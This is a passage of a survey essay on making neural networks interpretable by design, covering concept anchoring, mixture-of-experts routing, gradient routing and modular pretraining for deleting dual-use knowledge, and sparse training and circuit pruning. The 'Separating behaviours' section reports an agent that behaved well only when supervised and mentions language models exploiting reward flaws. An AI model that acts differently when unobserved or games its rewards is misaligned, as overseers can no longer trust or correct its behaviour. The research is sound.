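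To test whether the classifier used an axis, Chen and colleagues shuffled that axis's values between images. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the classifier worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms. But in an early layer, this axis mainly responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, so it encoded less than its name implies. Chen and colleagues also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, occur together. Sparse Concept Anchoring largely avoids this conflict because it constrains only the concepts it anchors, and it also needs far fewer labels.

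Fraser's earlier post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes several other predecessors. Centre loss, a technique from face recognition, learns a central point for each class and penalises each example's distance from it. Other methods choose the points in advance, as anchoring does, or place prototypes in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. These methods generally organise all the classes in a dataset, whereas Fraser wanted to fix one or two concepts and leave the others free.

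The sphere comes partly from nGPT, a transformer that normalises its weights and activations to length 1. Fraser and Wielopolski cite a finding that nGPT learns 4 to 20 times faster than an ordinary transformer. Keeping vectors on a sphere therefore need not make a language model less competitive, but the finding doesn't show whether anchoring would.

### Geometric constraints in language models

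Researchers have tested penalties like the separation term on language models, but without anchoring any concepts. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that activation vectors in small models such as GPT-2 tend to bunch into a narrow cone, and that this happens less in larger models of the same family. A penalty that spreads the vectors across the sphere raised average benchmark scores by 1.17 points when used throughout pretraining.

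Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, found smaller benefits. They continued training nine models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, on ten African languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, penalising similarity between final-layer vectors reduced their average cosine similarity by 0.20, compared with 0.02 for ordinary training. Performance improved only marginally, and only in the larger models. Some earlier studies of such penalties had found gains, while others had found no effect or harm. These experiments suggest that developers can reshape a language model's latent space with little loss of performance, but they don't show that the result is easier to interpret.

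In July 2026, Fraser began testing anchoring in a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", using 216 colours. The labels show which equations contain red but not which token is red, much as a document might be labelled as containing a lie without the lie being marked. Fraser therefore used a "soft minimum", which concentrates the anchor's pull on the token whose vector is already closest. This selected the red token in each equation.

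In six preregistered experiments, Fraser found that red aligned with its anchor while the model's accuracy stayed essentially unchanged. Without repulsion, the anchor also pulled in all the other colours. A constant anchor weight worked this time, but the repulsion still needed a schedule. Some of his preregistered hypotheses failed. The results show that a concept can be placed in a transformer, but Fraser had not yet tested suppressing or deleting it when he reported them.

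### Do related concepts gather round an anchor?

Fraser hopes that anchored concepts will attract related ones during training. A developer could then label a few clear cases of deception and find subtler ones close to the same direction. In his early colour networks, he anchored red and confined bright colours to a plane, and the other hues formed a colour wheel.

This is weak evidence, because colours have a built-in geometry. Orange lies between red and yellow in the input, and preserving that relation helps a network reconstruct colours. Fraser also found the red-green-blue colour cube in a transformer he trained without an anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski describe the anchor as rotating the colour wheel until red reaches the chosen direction. The anchor may therefore orient the structure without doing much to create it.

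Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Gradient Routing*, using a related method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and reserved one dimension of its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, for the word "California". When the model was learning to predict that word, they let updates pass through only this dimension in layers 6 to 18.

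After training, Cloud and colleagues ranked the model's output tokens by how closely they aligned with the reserved dimension. Versions of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which the researchers had routed. Adding a single number to the dimension also steered the model towards writing about California. They call the gathering of related words "absorption". They suggest that once part of the network has learned something useful, the model also uses it on unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so there is less pressure during training to learn the same thing elsewhere.

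Absorption makes the attractor hypothesis more plausible for language, but it comes from gradient routing, which restricts learning updates, whereas anchoring penalises activations. Nobody has shown that anchoring also causes absorption. If it does, deleting a concept may damage related ones. For example, deleting California may damage the model's knowledge of Oregon and Texas if they share its dimension. A direction for deception might also come to represent fiction, bluffing in games and the ability to recognise fraud, which a developer would probably want to keep.

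### Labels, crowding and copies elsewhere

Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages automatically or from information about their source, and they expect the method to tolerate labelling errors. But the errors in the colour experiments were unusually harmless, because the chance of a label rose smoothly with redness and a wrongly labelled colour was therefore nearly red. Labels for deception would tend to miss lies that nobody has caught, as the training data for lie detectors does.

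Repulsion could make this worse. Fraser argues that anchoring doesn't encourage a model to hide a concept, because it only suggests where to represent the concept. That is true of the attractive penalties, but the repulsive ones apply to every example. They would push an unlabelled lie away from the direction reserved for deception, with no label to pull it back. Absorption might overcome this push, but Fraser's experiments don't test that. Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and recommended the project for funding, is wary of moving straight to a concept as abstract as deception and wants to see simpler interventions in small language models first.

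Adding more anchors is also difficult because each has its own penalties and schedule. The failed attempt to delete red suggests that even one concept's penalties can overload a tiny network. A large model has far more room. Ten reserved dimensions would take up about 0.2% of a 4,096-dimensional layer, but a thousand would take up about a quarter, and other features could no longer share those dimensions through superposition. The method is therefore better suited to a short list of dangerous concepts than to a vocabulary like Steerling's. Fraser and Wielopolski do not know how many anchors a model can hold before its performance suffers.

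The most serious obstacle is that a transformer may represent the concept in more than one place. Fraser criticises post-hoc methods because a search can miss redundant copies of a concept, but an anchor doesn't rule out such copies either. In the colour autoencoder, all the information had to pass through four or five numbers. In a transformer, later layers can use attention to retrieve information from other tokens, and networks can learn to use other directions when one is blocked.

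One of Fraser's own experiments illustrates the risk. He trained an unanchored transformer on both colour names and hexadecimal codes, so that "red" and "#f00" meant the same colour. The model learned separate representations for the two vocabularies, and so did a version that learned to mix colours between them. An anchor trained on the word "red" might therefore not capture the code.

Larger models may present a similar problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured which direction most increases a language model's tendency to produce words related to a concept in different contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. They were more alike in later layers, but their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most models. These models were trained without anchoring, which might bring the directions closer together.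 To find out, researchers would have to delete an anchored concept from a transformer and check whether the model can still use it in contexts that the labels did not cover.

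## Modular networks: giving different jobs to different parts

Sparse Concept Anchoring reserves a direction in latent space for a concept, while a modular network reserves some of its weights for each job, so one part might handle medical text and another computer code. If the parts really divide the work this way, an auditor could tell what kind of computation is under way from which part is active, and a developer could remove an ability by deleting the part responsible.

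### Experts, assembled networks and transformers

Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. A mixture of experts divides the possible inputs among several small networks, called experts, and a gating network sets how much each expert contributes. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that the gate in these early systems tended to send similar inputs to the same expert.

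In 2016, Jacob Andreas and colleagues gave the parts explicit jobs. Their neural module networks answered questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question. For "What colour is the bus?", a parser would produce a plan in which one module finds the bus and passes its location to another that names the colour. The modules kept their weights between questions, so the system could recombine them to answer new ones. The plan showed which modules ran and in what order. But the modules learned only from the final answers, so nothing guaranteed that the "find" module did the job it was named for.

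This design required people to decide in advance which modules the questions would need, and a parsing mistake produced the wrong network. Choosing modules in advance is manageable for short questions about pictures, but nobody can list all the operations needed to continue an arbitrary piece of text. A transformer applies the same layers to every input and learns through attention how to move information between words, so it doesn't need such a list and can train on ordinary text. As computing power grew, this generality proved more useful than hand-designed modules, in line with Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

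### How a router chooses experts

Mixtures of experts returned in large language models because they save compute. In these models, many experts replace the single block of neurons in a transformer layer. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, selects the few with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights gᵢ. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

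where x is the activation vector entering the layer and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The weight is zero for every expert that the router didn't select, so the layer doesn't have to run those experts.

Suppose a layer's router gives its two experts scores of 2 and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the experts' outputs are 10 and 5, the layer produces 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 5 = 9.4. If the router instead keeps only the first expert and gives it a weight of 1, the layer produces 10 and runs one expert instead of two.

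This arithmetic does not give the experts meaningful jobs. Gao and colleagues point out that developers usually design routing to balance the load between experts, not to make the model easier to understand. These models are therefore a good test of whether a modular form leads to meaningful specialisation by itself.

### Tasks with a known division of labour

Nobody knows the correct way to divide up the work of predicting text, so Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, invented tasks for which they did know. In the simplest, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. It has to output

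y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own α and β, so a network with R modules could use a separate module for each rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network.

| Network | What determines how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| Undivided | Nothing, since it has only one module |
| Free routing | The modules' own confidence, based on the numbers and the label |
| Routing by label | A learned function of the label alone |
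| Assigned modules | The researchers, who give each rule its own module |

In an experiment with about 20,000 models, trained on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, networks with assigned modules usually performed best, and their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. Networks that learned their own routing generally outperformed an undivided network, but often only by a small margin.

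The learned routers left some modules almost idle while others handled several rules. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse, and one of their measures of it is

1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

Collapse is zero when four modules share the work equally, and 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 when the least-used module does 5% of it. As the number of rules increased, collapse and the match between modules and rules both got worse, even when the router saw only the label. The architecture could express a better division of labour, but training did not produce it.

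Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings, and suggest that penalising uneven use of modules might help. Balanced use alone isn't enough, because in their tests, choosing modules at random avoided collapse but produced no useful specialisation. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) tries to improve on load balancing by grouping training examples that would change the weights in compatible ways. This raised accuracy on English text classification, but that isn't evidence that a person could describe what each expert does.

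### Modules that nobody designed

Ordinary networks can develop modules too. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for them in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by freezing a trained network and learning a mask that kept or removed each weight. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight it kept. The surviving weights are the module for that part.

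A network trained to add and multiply used largely separate weights for the two operations in its middle layers, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find meaningful parts after training. But a simple feedforward network trained to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, learned addition twice, even though a single adding module could have done both. Removing the weights needed for the first sum reduced the network's accuracy on that sum to 20%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 94%.

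Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether two tasks share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on whether they need the same computation. An auditor trying to delete a function could therefore find a real module, correctly describe what it does and remove it, and the network might still have another module that does the same thing.

Image classifiers also had weights that mattered for only one class. Removing the weights for aeroplanes made one classifier mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. These modules are distinct, but the label "aeroplane" describes only what the network loses without the weights, not what they compute.

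### What do experts in language models specialise in?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary transformers. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language, by training probes to detect the concepts from between 1 and 64 neurons. Probes limited to one neuron did much better on the experts, so more concepts had a neuron of their own.

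The neurons were cleaner in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, also had cleaner neurons than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

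These results describe the best neurons, not typical ones, because Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and expert for each concept. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

They then used a language model to label hundreds of experts, based on texts in which each expert was highly active. The labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, more often than broad subjects such as biology. Other researchers disagree about how specialised experts are. The remote-sensing survey cites an analysis of OLMoE that found strong specialisation, with some experts focused on particular parts of the training data. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that a "standing committee" of experts serves every domain, and cites 2025 research in which routing only weakly matched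 the subjects people would recognise.

*RouterInterp* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Text contains far more topics, grammatical constructions and patterns of reasoning than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The paper proposes that these are often unrelated, like the features a polysemantic neuron responds to, so a single label such as "medicine" often wouldn't fit. For example, an expert could close brackets in LaTeX and also do something different in French recipes. A label based on the texts that activate it most might describe one job correctly and omit the other.

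The router's choices are still useful to an auditor because they record exactly which experts ran. But to find out what an expert did, the auditor has to investigate it much like any other part of a trained model.

### Experts designed to be readable

Some researchers have redesigned the experts so that each has a simpler job. Gao and colleagues describe three approaches. The first makes each expert internally simpler. For example, MoE-X uses ReLUs in its experts so that few neurons are active at once, which helps separate features.

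Monet and MxD instead use so many experts that each can be very specialised. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts would take too much memory, so these designs build them from shared pieces. For instance, 500 first halves and 500 second halves combine into 250,000 experts. The layer works rather like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that its entries are part of the model's own computation. But routing becomes more delicate, and training can leave many experts underused.

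A third approach ties the router to categories people have chosen. Apollo-MoE, for example, organises its experts by language family. This determines which inputs reach an expert, but not what the expert learns from them. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) warns that experts with different assigned roles may still learn heavily overlapping representations.

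Such designs are a promising way to get cleaner units, but researchers still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of experts do.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues used to reserve a dimension for "California", gives a part its job by controlling which examples it learns from. In ordinary training, each example changes a weight w by

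Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, η is the step size, and the derivative, or gradient, measures how the loss changes with the weight. Gradient routing adds a mask m that depends on the example's label:

Δw = −η m ∂L/∂w

Suppose a passage about viruses produces a gradient of 0.4 for a general weight and 0.3 for a weight reserved for virology, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights by −0.04 and −0.03. With masks of 0 and 1, only the reserved weight changes. The model still uses both weights to predict the passage.

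Strictly speaking, the formula describes a later version, selective gradient masking, from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The original method blocks the gradient as it travels back through the activations, which also disturbs the updates to other weights. The later version also sets the reserved weights to zero while training on text known to be harmless, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them, and it trains everything normally on unlabelled text. Developers can then remove the knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero permanently.

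A developer who can label virology text could leave it out of training, which is called data filtering. This works very well if the labels are complete. The argument for gradient routing is mainly about text that the labels miss.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. They also tried a design with one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and had seen far more text.

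In gradient routing, the model also uses the reserved weights when it processes unlabelled text. This allows absorption, the effect that linked Oregon and Texas to California's dimension.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The share that escaped deletion was smaller in larger models, though they tested none above 64 million parameters. They also found that Spanish text updated the reserved weights more strongly than English text did, even with the masks turned off.

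### Deleting biology and virology

A large increase in loss after deleting neurons doesn't prove that a model has lost only the intended knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on text about biological threats and by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

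A short period of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then let the model relearn from two passages about biological threats. Its loss on text about biological threats remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on web text. The 0.18 increase was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. The result is positive, but it depended on repairing the model first.

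Shilov and colleagues got a cleaner result with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At any given level of performance on general topics, deleting these parts removed more knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles, and more than also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The performance penalty was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

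They then retrained the models on biology. If the general weights still contained a copy of the knowledge, it should return quickly. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match one trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
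| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The unlearning method, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, had mostly hidden it. Selective gradient masking left the model with about as little of that knowledge as a model that had never been trained on the articles. This result is much stronger evidence that the part contained the knowledge than the increase in loss alone is.

### Several removable modules in one model

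*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each layer a separate small module for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each of five such versions would take five times as much compute.

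Roland and colleagues measure performance with a "compute ratio", the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match the tested model's loss. In a test on children's stories, a 26-million-parameter model scored 0.94 on general stories, and the filtered model scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, they scored 0.61 and 0.65. The scores on the deleted topic are well above zero because a model that has learned English can predict much of a story on an unfamiliar topic.

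They also trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers. With complete labels, GRAM kept the wanted knowledge and removed the rest about as well as filtering did, and its general performance was nearly the same as an ordinary model's. Relearning from about half a million tokens did not undo the removal, although an attacker with much more data could probably recover some of the knowledge.

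But a simpler method did equally well. It trains a model without the sensitive subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on each of those subjects. GRAM did better when half the training data had no labels, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's modules also worked well together, whereas using several adapters at once generally made the model worse.

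GRAM continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the performance gap between retained and deleted subjects grew with size. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion departed from the trend, which they attribute to their settings. They measured only how well the models predict text, and don't know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

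### Separating behaviours

The same approach can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost. In most episodes, the training system couldn't detect which one the agent had reached, and the agent could tell when it was unsupervised. When they rewarded the agent in the usual way, it learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and to seek out nearby ghosts when unsupervised.

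They then gave the agent two experts and used the supervised episodes to train one for diamonds and the other for ghosts. With only the diamond expert switched on, the agent did about as well with 5% supervision as the other methods did with six times as much. This is encouraging for alignment because the agent's misbehaviour depended on whether anyone could catch it, but a 25-square grid is far simpler than the settings in which language models might deceive people. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar method to language models that learn to exploit flaws in their rewards.

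### When a module's name can be trusted

A reader can learn something true about a module's function from its boundary if deleting the module removes that function, leaves other abilities intact, and makes the function slow to relearn. The relearning test is especially important because Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same operation twice. Neither a router's choices nor the name a designer gives a module can establish any of this. The best evidence so far is for selective gradient masking and GRAM, on broad subjects in fairly small models.

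Even then, a module's name is only as precise as the labels on its training data. Deleting a module trained on cybersecurity papers removes knowledge that helps defenders as well as attackers. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary biology to separate. GRAM's separation isn't strict either. In the 800-million-parameter model, the general weights also learned from about half of the labelled batches, which makes the model better at the labelled subject but makes knowledge of that subject harder to isolate.

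These methods also leave the inside of each module unexplained. Cloud and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers may be able to control a few dangerous abilities without understanding the whole network. This is reasonable for virology, where developers may only need to delete the ability. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, since a virology module could be active both when the model explains a vaccine and when it helps design a pathogen.

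## Training networks with few connections or few active neurons

A module can have a clear function even when nobody can interpret its neurons, so some researchers impose structure on the neurons themselves. They limit how many neurons can be active at once or how many connections each can have. They don't choose which concepts the neurons represent, but they hope these limits will result in each neuron or connection having a simple function.

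### An activation function that favours single neurons

Anthropic tried this in 2022 by changing the non-linear function in a transformer's blocks of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax weights add up to 1, so neurons with large inputs suppress the rest. Suppose a feature occupies one neuron out of four, giving the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the same feature is spread equally across all four neurons, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, but SoLU shrinks it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This favors networks that put each feature in its own neuron.

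On its own, SoLU made neurons more readable, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed size. With LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

To measure readability, the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the texts that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. They examined only 60 neurons from each, so the difference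 is about five neurons and could be due to chance.

LayerNorm also seems to have reintroduced superposition. It gives the same output for (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) as for (4, 0, 4, 0), so it can restore features that SoLU has shrunk. For example, one neuron appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm many of its weaker activations came from unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models carried features in small activations, where someone inspecting the neurons would miss them. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does the rest of the time.

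### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* why Anthropic had given up on this approach. They had expected a model without superposition to be readable but much less capable. To test this, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

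They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each determines the next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favours the polysemantic neuron.

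Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model, in which each neuron responds to only one feature. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which minimise squared error, a loss that does not necessarily reward mixing several features in one neuron. But their example of training that does reward mixing depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, each could respond to one feature and the loss would be zero. A language model may always have more features than neurons, but a much wider network would at least reduce the shortage.

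### Keeping a tenth of the neurons active

A milder limit on active neurons may still help. The essay *Training for Interpretability* compares several methods on a model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The most successful method kept the 10% of neurons with the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero.

The essay measures polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activation is distributed over different kinds of context, using the entropy

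H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the neuron's activation that falls in category i. A neuron active only in passages about animals has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in four categories has an entropy of 2. The table also gives the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which was 19.8 for the ordinary model.

| Method | Change in polysemanticity | Increase in perplexity |
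|---|---|---|
| Only the top 10% of neurons active | −30% | 0.7 |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself | −20% | 0.5 |
| Penalty on total activation | −5% | 3 |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | +15% | 1.5 |

Keeping the top 10% raised perplexity by only 3.5%. The correlation penalty lowered correlation between neurons by about 40%, but it made individual neurons harder to interpret. A neuron can be uncorrelated with all the others and still respond to an arbitrary mixture, such as mammals and verbs. Work on concept whitening had already shown that decorrelation alone does not produce interpretable axes.

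The success of the top-10% rule is less clear than the table suggests. About 35% of the neurons never became active on the test stories. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations needed fewer active entries than one trained on the ordinary model's, but it reconstructed the activations less well. The neurons that remained active may therefore still have mixed features together. In a manual check, 9 of 20 neurons had one clear meaning, compared with 5 of 20 in the ordinary model, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

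### Transformers whose weights are mostly zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead. In their models, trained at OpenAI on Python code, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons or channels would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it. The researchers could also widen the model without adding non-zero weights, so that more features could have their own neuron.

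After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it one of the largest. They started training with all the weights in use and gradually tightened the limit over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, though much more mildly, usually keeping one in four.

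They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations of some code. They treat a model as a graph. Its nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. To isolate a circuit, they give every node an on-off switch and train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

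task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

The aim is to find the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Switched-off nodes keep a constant value, their average activation over the training data, a method called mean ablation.

### Following one circuit from input to output

One of these circuits closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first block of neurons, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark.

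A later attention head uses both neurons. Attention multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each token so far, converts the products into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. In this head, the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is constant.

For example, suppose the query is 1 and the text has five tokens. The key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, so the softmax gives the mark a weight of 0.99. The value is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 at the other tokens, so the head outputs 0.99 for a double mark and −0.99 for a single one. A positive output makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative output makes it predict a single one.

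The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task. Some nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a positive value, averages the values over the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets, while a flat list of the same length has an average of 0.1, so the model writes one.

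This method should fail on long lists. With two opening brackets in 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should close only one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. They also made the unpruned model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. These are correct predictions about inputs not used to find the circuit, the strongest kind of evidence on Shi and colleagues' scale. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, at about a day of work each, and chose all three because they seemed simple.

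### Smaller circuits for much more compute

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training data equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many edges. To test whether the model needed a circuit, they ablated it and left everything else intact, and the model became much worse at the task.

Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider, with the same number of non-zero weights, gave smaller circuits and a more capable model. Training for longer also made the model more capable, but generally enlarged its circuits. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

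The greatest obstacle is compute. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's non-zero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

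This is by far the largest loss of competitiveness among the methods covered so far, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to GPT-3's level of ability and looking for patterns that might recur in dense models. They have also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's activations and a dense model's.

### When pruning finds a circuit the model doesn't use

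A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows programme replicated the main experiments on small models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests suggested they often misrepresented what the complete model was doing.

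In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training on ordinary stories gives a model no reason to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed around 10 nodes. But if pruning only revealed what a model already did, it should not have found a small circuit for the nonsense task at all.

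Cancellation is one way this could happen. Suppose that after a man's name, node A adds 2 to the score for "is" and node B subtracts 2, and that neither node is active after a woman's name. In the complete model the score is 0 in both cases. Switching off B raises the score to 2 for men's names and leaves it at 0 for women's, so the pruned network's score depends on gender. Mean ablation doesn't prevent this. If half the names are men's, it fixes B's contribution at its average of −1, and the scores become 1 for men's names and −1 for women's.

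Nodes also changed roles after pruning. One had negative activations for women's names in the pruned network but positive activations for men's names in the complete model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned network. In a circuit for the pronoun task, the complete model attended to the earlier name, while the pruned network attended equally to every word. The pruned network still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

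The pruned circuits could also fail where the complete model succeeded. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", a network can choose "him" because Leo is a man or because Mia is a woman. Both rules work if the two people always have different genders, as they did in the sentences used for pruning. The complete model was right on 89% of sentences when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second name. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched, which suggests they used only the second name.

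### Faulty pruning or faulty training?

These failures show a fault in the pruning, but they don't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model. The replication's author drew the same distinction. But the main evidence for sparse training, the 16-fold difference in circuit size, also came from pruning. Sparse models may still have smaller circuits when extracted more faithfully, but someone needs to repeat the comparison to find out. The bracket result is more secure because Gao and colleagues tested its predictions on the complete model.

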